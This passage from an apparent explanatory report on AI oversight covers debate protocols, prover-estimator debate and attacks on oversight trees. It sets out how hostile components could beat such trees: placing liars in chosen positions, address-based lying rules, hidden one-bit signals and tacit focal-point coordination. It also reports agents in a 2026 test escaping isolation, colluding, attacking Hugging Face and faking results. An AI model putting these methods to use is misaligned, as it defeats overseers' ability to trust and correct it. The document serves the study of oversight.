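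The judge hears much the same exchange whether the argument is honest or dishonest. One debater says that the chance of an error anywhere is small, and the other says that it is large. The steps that the judge checks all turn out to be correct if the argument is honest, and almost all of them do if it is dishonest.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could open a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next move, but expected that it would be hard to explain the suspicion to a judge. For example, a physicist who has solved many similar problems may feel that a certain approach makes a problem messy, but have no argument for this beyond that experience.

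Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps were wrong.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ordinary judges can miss a flaw in an argument even when someone else knows where it is. In 2020, Ought, a research organisation that studied how people solve problems by breaking them into small pieces, tested whether judges who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true conclusions from false ones.

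An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim, true or not, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step. The people who judged the steps did not see the review. Some saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations.

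Ought made three versions of each argument: the bare claim (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps. Judges made 2,722 judgements across all depths, and at least four people judged each step. A tree passed only if all its steps passed.

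Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance, so judges couldn't have been relying on what they already knew about the films. Results for the depth-2 trees depended heavily on how Ought combined the judgements of each step. One setting was whose judgement counted, from the most doubtful judge (the 1st percentile) to the middle one (the 50th), and the other was how high that judgement had to be. In the table, precision is the share of passed claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that passed.

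| Judgement that counted | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th percentile | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Ought chose the settings in the top row after seeing the data, by looking for the highest recall with precision above 0.80. With those settings, the trees passed 11 claims, 10 of them true, so passing one more false claim would have cut precision to 0.83. At 0.60, the trees did only a little better than the 0.49 they would have got by passing every claim. The best settings let the most doubtful judge decide, which makes sense when one bad step can ruin an argument. Ought could not tell whether depth 2 was better than depth 1, where the best precision was 0.82 and recall 0.36.

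Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% on most steps, even for claims the experts had written to be false.

Ought then examined nine false claims that had passed with the 25th-percentile judgement and a 50% threshold. In eight of the nine, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing, much as the students in the fault-tree study overlooked missing branches. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight of the nine errors.

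One argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. None of the subclaims linked the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics, and the judges didn't notice.

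The second expert couldn't point it out either, because a rebuttal could contain only quotations. Even when the review did contradict a claim, the contradiction was often too spread out to quote. In another case, the claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Several remarks elsewhere in the review suggested they were adults, including one that mentioned a college graduate, but these remarks were hard to fit into one short quotation.

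In the general pattern Ought described, a quotation on its own might make a false claim seem more than 60% likely, while the whole review made it seem less than 10% likely. A 200-character rebuttal covers 4% of a 5,000-character review. Sometimes a 300-character rebuttal would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered throughout the review.

The same limit also affected true claims. Of the 12 that failed at these settings, six failed partly because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. In one review, a paragraph describing a character's bad day showed that the reviewer admired the film, though no single sentence in it gave much indication of the film's quality. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the failures.

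These trees were small, with about four steps each, and the second expert knew what was wrong. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations as well as quotations. This would have helped in the Chinese example, but it would not help with an obfuscated argument, because no one could write the explanation.

### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

In ordinary debate, the honest side has to find the flaw. *Prover-estimator debate*, proposed by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras in 2025, lets the honest side express doubt without saying where the error is. Their first version defined stability, a condition explained below, in a way that broke the main theorem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected the mistake.

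Two models take part. The *prover* defends an answer, and the *estimator* says how likely claims are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
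5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the models repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. At the bottom, a human judges the final claim.

The prover earns a small reward at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first probability. Each later round compares the estimator's new probabilities with the one it gave for the parent claim. If the new probabilities imply that the earlier one was wrong, and the prover predicted the direction of the error, the prover gains in proportion to the error. If it predicted the wrong direction, it loses the same amount. In the last round, the human's answer replaces the new probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so catching the estimator in an error late in the debate makes up for all earlier losses.

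In the pump example, the estimator has information that exactly one of the 100 claims is false, but not which one. It can consistently assign a 100% probability to the pump being unsafe and a 99% probability to each claim being true, because each claim has a 1% chance of being the false one.

Suppose the prover picks a claim and says that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 times the stake if the claim is true and loses 0.99 times the stake if it is false. The expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying "too high" also gives an expected gain of zero, so a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't profit from hiding it.

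In practice, the prover would have to spread the 100 claims over several levels, because the estimator assigns a probability to every combination of answers. A set of 100 yes-or-no claims has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, while a set of ten has only 1,024.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results. The first, *completeness*, concerns an honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way of splitting the question. Its expected reward against any estimator, however powerful, is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the guaranteed expected reward is 1/256 of the final stake.

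The second result, *soundness*, concerns dishonest provers. For any prover strategy, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. A prover that is right half the time therefore receives about half the reward of one that is always right, so training for reward should favour correct answers.

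The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a false answer from the prover may still be accepted on some of them. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs this estimator by correcting its probabilities whenever the prover could tell them apart from the truth, and each correction requires the true answers. Real training would have to find a similar estimator without those answers.

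The theorem also assumes that the two models have access to the same knowledge. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the method, a reader asked what happens if only the prover has information about where the flaw is. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, because a much stronger prover could use arguments that the estimator can't defend against. A hospital could not rely on the method if the pump's maker supplied a prover that had information about the battery and the hospital's estimator did not.

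### What stability excludes

An argument is *ρ-stable* if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim changes the probability of the parent claim by at most ρ × ε. If a claim needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, lowering the probability of each subclaim from 100% to 99% can lower the probability of the parent from 100% to 0%, because each subclaim may be false in a different 1% of cases, so that one is always false. Here ρ is 100.

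This is why a true argument can fail. Suppose the pump doses accurately under all 100 conditions. A dishonest estimator can still say that each claim is 99% likely and the whole is certainly false, which is what the honest estimator said about the faulty pump. The prover knows that every 99% should be 100%, but correcting one earns only 0.01 times the stake. Unless the stakes rise about a hundredfold each round, this doesn't make up for what the prover lost earlier. The rules can't distinguish the two cases, so they let the estimator win both. Instability therefore makes the method miss useful answers, but it doesn't make the method accept false ones.

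*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stability a more intuitive meaning. It studies a simpler debate in which the prover claims an answer for each subclaim, and a challenger either objects that the argument is too sensitive or randomly picks a subclaim to examine. If the prover's main claim is false, a challenger that weights its random choice correctly has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. The table gives three examples.

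| What the parent claim requires | ρ | Chance of picking a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| All of 100 subclaims | 100 | At least 1% |
| A majority of 99, with 50 claimed true | 50 | At least 2% |
| A majority of 99, with 66 claimed true | About 4 | At least 25% |

In the last case, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false before the majority changes, so random checks are likely to find a false one fairly soon. The challenger needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which claims are false. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one applies to every question separately.

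The chances multiply over levels. A tree with three levels of 99-way majority votes has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If about two thirds of the claims at each vote are supposed to be true, the chance is at least about 1 in 4 per level, so one debate has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer. Around 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it.

This doesn't help with arguments that need every step. If 100 claims are arranged in two levels of ten, ρ is 10 at each level, so the total is 10 × 10 = 100 questions, the same as checking every claim. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can use far fewer than ρ^d questions to the human if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use the human's verdicts but nothing about how the human reaches them.

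Safety claims often have this difficult form, because a device is safe only if nothing important is wrong with it. The top of the pump tree is manageable because only three branches must all have good results, which gives a ρ of 3, but a claim that the pump works under each of 1,000 conditions is not manageable. Mathematical proofs have the same form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that future systems could check proofs by computer and keep debate for claims that rest on messy evidence.

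They also showed that an argument can be made stable if each basic claim has enough independent evidence. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, and one blind spot shared by the sources can undo the benefit of adding more of them. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* works this out for the 2025 version.

Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. The 2025 definition ruled out any argument in which errors could build up at all. The corrected definition now allows some build-up, but the trade-off worsens with every level.

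Barnes also saw some reasons for hope. The method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every false claim, and the honest debaters in the physics tests might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. She mentioned a likely counterexample from Christiano, a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated text. The model might interpret a sentence correctly but have no compact argument to offer a person who doesn't speak the language.

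### Which distributed attacks this covers

The theorem best handles arguments with a single false step among many true ones. Soundness does not require the stability assumption, so a dishonest prover gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw. Protection against other forms of distributed manipulation depends on different assumptions.

The misleading pump review left out a question, but none of its steps was false. The theorems assume that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct answer for the parent. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this, and a debater who proposes a split that fails the check loses at once. The pump review should fail this check, because all its answers can be right while the pump is unsafe. But this means the theorems assume that someone will notice a missing question.

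Stability doesn't help here. The test-records node passes the pump if at least 95 of the 100 tests are accurate. When all 100 are accurate, six would have to become inaccurate to change the result, so ρ is about 17. Adding more tests on mains power with the same pass mark would leave the argument at least as stable but reveal nothing about the battery.

Barnes and Christiano had seen a similar problem in their own debates, where a dishonest debater made correct claims that added up to a misleading impression. They added a question to every round about which conclusion the answers support, and the opponent can dispute the answer to it. An honest debater could use that dispute to raise the battery. But Ought's judges faced much the same question and often failed to notice what was missing. A capable opponent rewarded for finding gaps might do better, if it knows enough about pumps to think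 of the battery.

Slanted wording can also get past the protocol because the human's answer settles the last round. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account imagined judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable. The prover could exploit this habit because it writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue. Irving accepted that systematic human error could make the full tree unsafe before the debate rules applied, and called it a big issue. Stability only loosely limits the damage. With ρ = 4 at each of three levels, a shared error of one percentage point at the bottom could grow to as much as 64 points at the top.

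A debater can also give the right verdict while conveying a message nobody asked for. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) gave the example of a debater that correctly shows a bridge to be unsafe, but picks evidence hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody had asked about the cause. In the older form of debate they analysed, one side reports a probability at each step and the other challenges reports that are too far off. The reporting side can convey a hidden message without losing by shifting every report slightly in the same direction.

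The amount of information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the nudge's size. In the most permissive case the theorem covers, nudges must stay below about 0.04 percentage points to guarantee that the result barely changes. Sending a clear message with nudges that small would take on the order of millions of steps, so this mainly threatens very long debates.

Their remedy is to average the errors over a window of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel, which leaves a steady nudge visible, and a window of 256 steps is enough to expose a nudge at that limit. This requires the judge to do more checking. Averaging catches drift in numbers that someone can compare with a correct value, but it could not show that the bridge report had left out a competing explanation.

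### Attempts to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first full attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Stronger models judged the final claims. The researchers trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and updated it five times for each update to the prover.

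Neither model learned much. In the main run, which used the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even when it could see the passage.

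Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach, and argued that scale was not the only problem. Their experiment can't settle whether they are right, because models that struggle to split a claim sensibly or judge the pieces can't show what more capable models would learn. The trees were also shallow, and the researchers did not plant any hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test the problem that the protocol is meant to solve. Computing power limited the work, since training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

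*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a simpler kind of debate, in which one model offers a solution and another argues about it. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted, and RLAIF is training on feedback from AI systems. In one set-up, the second model is told to push the judge towards the wrong verdict by any means, including fabrication, but it may make only one argument. This is a hard test of a judge's resistance to lies, but a single argument leaves little room to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps.

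Irving wrote in 2025 that most experiments since the original debate work had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and hoped for datasets designed to provoke them. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who study each case in depth. She also wanted success to mean that the judges reach the right answer almost every time, not just that they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

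## Several untrusted components acting together

In a debate, a dishonest model faces an opponent that is rewarded for exposing it. A large oversight tree may contain thousands of models, and most of them have no such opponent. If some of them work together, the damage depends on both their number and their positions in the tree.

### A few errors in the right places

In a simplified tree, every node has three children and reports their majority answer. With ten levels, the tree has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, judges at the bottom. Suppose each judge says whether the pump is safe and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A node one level up is wrong only if at least two of its children are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Repeating the calculation with 2.8% in place of 10% gives 0.23% at the second level and about 1 in 63,000 at the third. By the tenth level,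 the chance of a wrong root answer is practically zero.

An adversary who can choose which judges to control needs only a small fraction of them. The adversary can decide the root's answer by controlling two of its three children, control each of those through two of its own three children, and so on down the tree. The number doubles at every level, so the adversary needs 2^d judges for a tree with d levels. For ten levels, that is 1,024 of 59,049 judges, or 1.7%. This is the minimum if all the other judges answer correctly, because a node gives a wrong answer only if at least two of its children do. In a single flat vote among the same judges, the adversary would need 29,525.

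The share of judges that the adversary needs is (2/3)^d, so it falls by a third with each extra level. The levels that remove random errors therefore also make the attack cheaper. The same judges can form trees of other shapes:

| Children per node | Levels | Judges needed | Share of all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 1.7% |
| 9 | 5 | 3,125 | 5.3% |
| 243 | 2 | 14,884 | 25.2% |
| 59,049 | 1 | 29,525 | 50.0% |

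A tight per-node input limit, which makes trees deeper, pushes a design towards the top of this table.

The attack is also hard to detect by checking the judges at the bottom level. The 1,024 hostile judges raise the error rate there from 10% to about 11.6%. Even an auditor who can find out the right answers and knows that honest judges are wrong exactly 10% of the time would have to check about 3,000 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

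### Can a better voting rule help?

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s. Ben-Or and Linial (1990), in *Collective coin flipping*, asked how a group can produce a random yes or no when some members cheat. In the simplest case, each honest member votes by flipping a fair coin, and the cheaters choose their votes after seeing everyone else's. A voter's *influence* is the probability that changing that vote would change the result.

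In the ten-level tree, a judge's vote changes the outcome only if the other two children disagree at every level on the way up. With coin-flip votes this happens half the time at each level, so each judge's influence is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In a flat majority vote among the same number of judges, it is about 1 in 305. In a tree of n judges, each judge's influence is about n^(−0.63), a result from Ben-Or and Linial that *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* restates.

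By this measure the tree is safer than the flat vote. A hundred cheats in the best positions can raise the chance of the result they want from 50% to at most 55% in the tree, but to about 66% in the flat vote. Ben-Or and Linial thought it remarkable that some of their schemes were so much more robust than majority voting.

The comparison reverses here because the honest votes are distributed differently. A flat vote has a margin of tens of thousands when honest judges nearly all agree, which is too large for a small group to overturn, but usually only a few hundred when they split evenly. The tree protects better than a flat vote against small groups on evenly balanced questions, but much worse against a well-placed group on questions that honest judges find easy.

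It is natural to look for a rule that does well in both cases, but Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that there is a limit to what any rule can do. Kahn and Kalai (2013), in *Functions without influential coalitions*, state the theorem as follows. Take any rule that turns n yes-or-no votes into one yes-or-no result. Let t be the probability that the result is yes when all the votes are independent fair coin flips. Then some voter has an influence of at least

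c × t(1 − t) × log n / n,

where c is a positive constant that is the same for every rule. A simpler argument guarantees only that some voter in a balanced rule has an influence of at least 1/n, so the theorem improves on it by a factor of about log n.

Applying the theorem repeatedly extends it to groups of cheats. An adversary takes control of the most influential voter, which raises the probability of the desired result by half that voter's influence, then repeats this with the most influential voter who remains. Each step raises the probability by at least an amount proportional to log n / n, so a number of steps proportional to n / log n is enough. For any balanced rule, either result and any ε above zero, a coalition of that size can force the result with probability at least 1 − ε, provided its members can vote last.

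The share of voters in such a coalition shrinks slowly as the group grows. It halves when the group goes from a million voters to a trillion. So if a fixed percentage of components is hostile and the adversary can choose which ones, the adversary can control any balanced rule once the group is large enough.

Ben-Or and Linial had already found a rule, *tribes*, that keeps each voter's influence about as low as the theorem allows. In *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*, their notes on a lecture by Linial, Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005) describe this level as the best one can hope for. The rule divides the voters into teams, and the result is yes if any team votes yes unanimously. For the pump, the judges could form 4,542 teams of 13, with three judges left over, and vote on whether it is unsafe. One team voting yes unanimously would be enough to reject it.

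| Rule for 59,049 judges | Influence of one judge on a coin-flip vote | Needed to pass an unsafe pump | Needed to reject a safe pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat majority | 1 in 305 | 29,525 | 29,525 |
| Ten levels of threes | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Any unanimous team of 13 | About 1 in 7,100 | 4,542 | 13 |

The last two columns assume that all the other judges answer correctly. The team rule would also handle honest mistakes well. If judges are wrong 10% of the time, about a quarter of the teams would unanimously reject an unsafe pump, and almost certainly none would unanimously reject a safe one. An adversary who wants to pass an unsafe pump must place a judge on practically every team. But the 13 judges on any one team can block a safe pump, so the rule suits a hospital that can tolerate false alarms far better than missed faults.

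Other rules are better at resisting coalitions, whichever result the coalition wants. Ajtai and Linial showed that under some nearly balanced rules, no coalition smaller than a constant times n / (log n)² can change the chance of either result by much. Nobody yet knows where the exact limit lies between that figure and n / log n.

### Judges who answer in words

These results are about yes-or-no votes, but a node in an oversight tree may return a number or a sentence, which changes the problem. Suppose each of n judges picks a number from 0 to n − 1, and the pump passes only if nobody picks 0. If every judge picks at random, it passes about 37% of the time. Any one judge can make it fail, but a small group can barely raise the chance that it passes, because everyone outside the group must still avoid 0.

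Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a small group can nevertheless always force at least one of the two results. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) proved this in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*. They showed that some coalition of at most a constant times n / √(log n) members can force one of the results with probability close to 1, however long the messages are.

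The proof starts by building a coalition to force a no, repeatedly adding a voter who can noticeably lower the chance of a yes. If a yes becomes very unlikely, these voters are the coalition. If no such voter is left before then, the remaining voters have so little power to push the result towards no that a different coalition, of at most about √n voters, can force a yes.

These theorems don't predict how a particular tree will behave, because they leave the constants open, assume the adversary sees every honest vote before choosing, and cover only one round of voting. With more rounds, designers have traditionally had the group elect a leader, according to *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping*. That works for producing a random bit, but a tree that left its verdict to one randomly chosen judge would lose the benefit of having many.

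The assumption that honest votes are coin flips matters more. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) extended the coalition result to independent voters who lean one way, though the coalition must be slightly larger. But this version shows only that a coalition can force *some* result, which may be the correct one if honest judges are right 90% of the time. To force the wrong result in a flat vote against such judges, an adversary would need about 44% of the votes. The theorems are therefore most worrying for closely balanced questions, where slanted wording also does the most damage.

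### Shuffling the judges

In the ten-level tree, the adversary's advantage came from choosing positions. An overseer can remove it by assigning components to positions at random, provided that the adversary can't predict or change the assignment. The 1,024 hostile judges then only slightly raise the rate of random error, and the tree removes such errors within a few levels. If honest judges are wrong 10% of the time, even a tree with 40% hostile judges would give a wrong root answer about 3 times in 100 million. Once the hostile share passes about 44%, more than half of the answers at the bottom are wrong, and the share of wrong answers grows at each level.

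Shuffling does nothing about errors that all copies share, because swapping one copy for another leaves the answer unchanged.

| Source of wrong answers | Share wrong at the bottom | Chance of a wrong root answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% | Practically zero |
| 1,024 hostile judges in chosen positions | 1.7% | Certain |
| 1,024 hostile judges in random positions | 1.7% | Practically zero |
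| A flaw that misleads every copy on one question in ten | 10% on average | 10% |

In the hostile rows, the other judges are assumed to be right. In the last row, extra levels make no difference because the judges are all wrong on the same one question in ten and all right on the rest.

Using a panel of different models reduces this problem, but much of it remains. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting their answers could raise that to three. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. A value of 2.2 for nine judges implies a correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, adding more similar judges could never raise the panel's worth above about 2.6 votes.

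*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate the models' shared flaws. Two forecasters who give an event a 60% chance will both be off by 40 points if it happens and by 60 if it doesn't, so their errors are correlated even if neither has made a mistake.

Choosing models with little in common should help. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models with the same developer, the same basic architecture or a similar size. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But Kim and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same.

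### Components that exchange messages

Components can share errors without coordinating. Hostile components that can communicate can also divide up the work and decide which of them should lie. The obvious precaution is to run every node separately, with no shared memory and no way to contact the others, but this protects the tree only if the separation works.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated as it had intended. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

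This was no oversight tree. Each agent had a test of its own to pass, and nobody was combining their answers into a verdict. But the incident bears on any design that relies on isolation, and several of the findings concern how the agents worked together:

- Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages.
- One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that came from it directly or through others.
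- Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own test, because the results would help the group.
- Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already established on the board joined it anyway. They expected it to help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The last two findings matter for oversight because rewarding components individually may not prevent this kind of cooperation. Some of these agents gave up their own chance of success without being rewarded for it, so a node rewarded for its own accuracy might still lie to benefit another node.

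The agents cooperated imperfectly. They duplicated work, got into conflicts, and by the end of the period METR examined had not found a general way to fool the test's scoring, which was their main aim. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and most never joined the board. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and described those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that the agents in the test had faked, all on a small scale, so the record of what each agent did was not fully trustworthy.

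Twelve hundred components would be far too few to control the ten-level tree unless they could choose their positions, in which case they would be more than enough. A message board could help them do so, because agents that compare their questions can work out where they are in the tree.

Even if every side channel were closed, nodes could still hide signals in the answers they pass up the tree. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether one copy of a model can hide a signal in ordinary-looking text for a separate copy to find. Most of the seven models did much worse once they had to avoid obvious signals, but one remained almost perfect. Models also detected signals from the same kind of model more reliably than from other kinds. A tight input limit leaves less room for such signals but can't remove them all, because a choice between two equally good wordings carries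 one bit, which is enough to tell another copy whether to lie.

### Components that act alike without a message

Copies of one model can also coordinate without communicating if each can predict what the others will do. People do this through *focal points*, options that stand out to everyone. If two people are offered a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any matching number would win.

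In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When told only to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on subtle cultural cues. Models from the same family matched far more often than mixed groups. More reasoning did not improve the models' results and sometimes worsened them.

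Suppose a tree asks three copies of a model each question and takes the majority answer. All three copies are hostile, but each lies on only one of 50 questions to limit the risk of detection. A lie succeeds only if at least two copies choose the same question. If they choose at random, this happens about 6% of the time. If one question stands out so much that each copy picks it with 70% probability, at least two copies will lie on that question 78% of the time. The copies exchange no messages, so an auditor who compared their logs would find no trace of an agreement.

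It is harder for copies of a model to act differently from one another than to act alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play each game once, without communicating. They told each copy only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, and 0 meant the worst outcome identical players could settle on where none would gain by changing strategy alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including the game in which players gain by choosing differently. Several smaller open models scored below −0.5 in that game because both copies kept making the same choice.

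Groups did much worse than pairs. In games with four to six players and three possible actions, almost every score was at or below 0. But Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the open models in groups, because running the two strongest models would have cost too much. The results therefore don't show how well current frontier models would coordinate in a group the size of an oversight tree.

Hostile copies may not need that skill if the tree gives them different information. The attack with 1,024 judges requires most copies to answer honestly and a few to lie in exactly the right places. Suppose every node numbers its children 0, 1 and 2, giving each judge a ten-digit address. If each judge lies only when its address contains no 0, exactly 2¹⁰ judges lie, two under each node that they need to control. A copy that can see its address can apply this rule on its own.

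Shuffling the copies would not prevent this, because they all follow the same rule and any copy assigned to an address will do the same thing there. The overseer would also have to hide the addresses. Christiano's condition for splitting queries helps, because a copy can infer little about a question's place in the tree if the question could have come from many different parent questions.

The copies would still need to share both the aim and the rule. They might get these from their original training, including data that another model wrote, or from a text they all read.

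### A node that turns against the tree

A node may also start out honest and later give up its original goals, as Udell feared. In one of Udell's examples, a person in HCH runs a powerful search program that returns a valid proof that many copies of the person will be tortured unless the person acts in a certain way. Udell noted that nobody had yet found a convincing threat of this kind, but thought some short text with a similar effect probably exists among the enormous number of possible messages.

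The turned node could then manipulate the nodes above it by selectively altering its answers, without having to turn its parent. A per-node input limit may stop it from passing on the text that turned it, as Udell hoped, but it can still report "handling error" when the evidence suggests a battery fault, which looks like any other answer to the parent.

A compromised node does more damage the higher it is in the tree. In the majority tree, controlling a node h levels above the bottom has the same effect as controlling 2^h well-placed judges below it, so one compromised node five levels up is equivalent to 32 compromised judges. Its two siblings can still outvote it. In the pump tree, however, only one node combines the incident reports, and if that node is compromised, it alone determines the branch's answer.

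Adding levels to the tree removes mistakes made at the bottom, but it doesn't remove the risk that a node turns. Suppose each node, at every level, has a 1% chance of turning and then always reports the wrong answer. However deep the tree is, the chance of a wrong root answer stays at about 1%, because the root itself turns 1% of the time. To lower it, several copies would have to combine the answers at each node, including the root, and they would all be at risk from a text that turns every copy that reads it.

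A turned node also chooses the questions for everyone below it, so it can act as a hostile decomposer for its whole part of the tree. If it has seven levels beneath it, 2,187 honest judges at the bottom work on whatever it asks. It can ask them for every sign that a nurse made a mistake and never mention the battery. Their truthful answers then make its report more convincing.

Whether a turned node can turn others depends on what it can show them. If it writes to three children and each has a 20% chance of turning, it turns 0.6 of them on average, and the spread soon dies out with about 2.5 turned nodes in total. At 40% it turns 1.2 on average, and the number grows at every level. An input limit that brings the chance below one in three therefore keeps one turned node from leading to hundreds, though that node's own answers may still be dishonest.

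### Correct pieces and a wrong total

A group of components can mislead an overseer even when none of them is hostile and every answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage and argue that this could happen when AI agents carry out safety research and combine it into an overall assessment of whether the next model is safe. Each piece of research may be correct, including its stated uncertainty, but the assessment can still be badly overconfident if the uncertainties are connected.

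In their example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers are treated as independent, the danger looks small. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the chance that the new model is dangerous is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, ten such results reduce the chance of danger to about 0.002%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a dangerous model is as likely as a safe one to produce all ten results. The chance of danger is then about 9%, more than 5,000 times as high. Another hundred papers based on the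 same theory would hardly change it.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, such connections can come from agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, or common methods and assumptions. Some are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique. Others appear only in groups of three or more. Suppose checks A and B each fail half the time, independently, and check C fails whenever exactly one of them does. Any two checks look independent. But whenever any check fails, exactly two do, so a majority vote is wrong 75% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if all three were independent.

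Connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

An overseer could avoid part of the problem by relying on a few key papers, whose connections would be easier to trace. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone then has to choose the papers, and if an agent chooses them, the overseer is trusting that agent's judgement about what matters. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from engineering safety cases, such as diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

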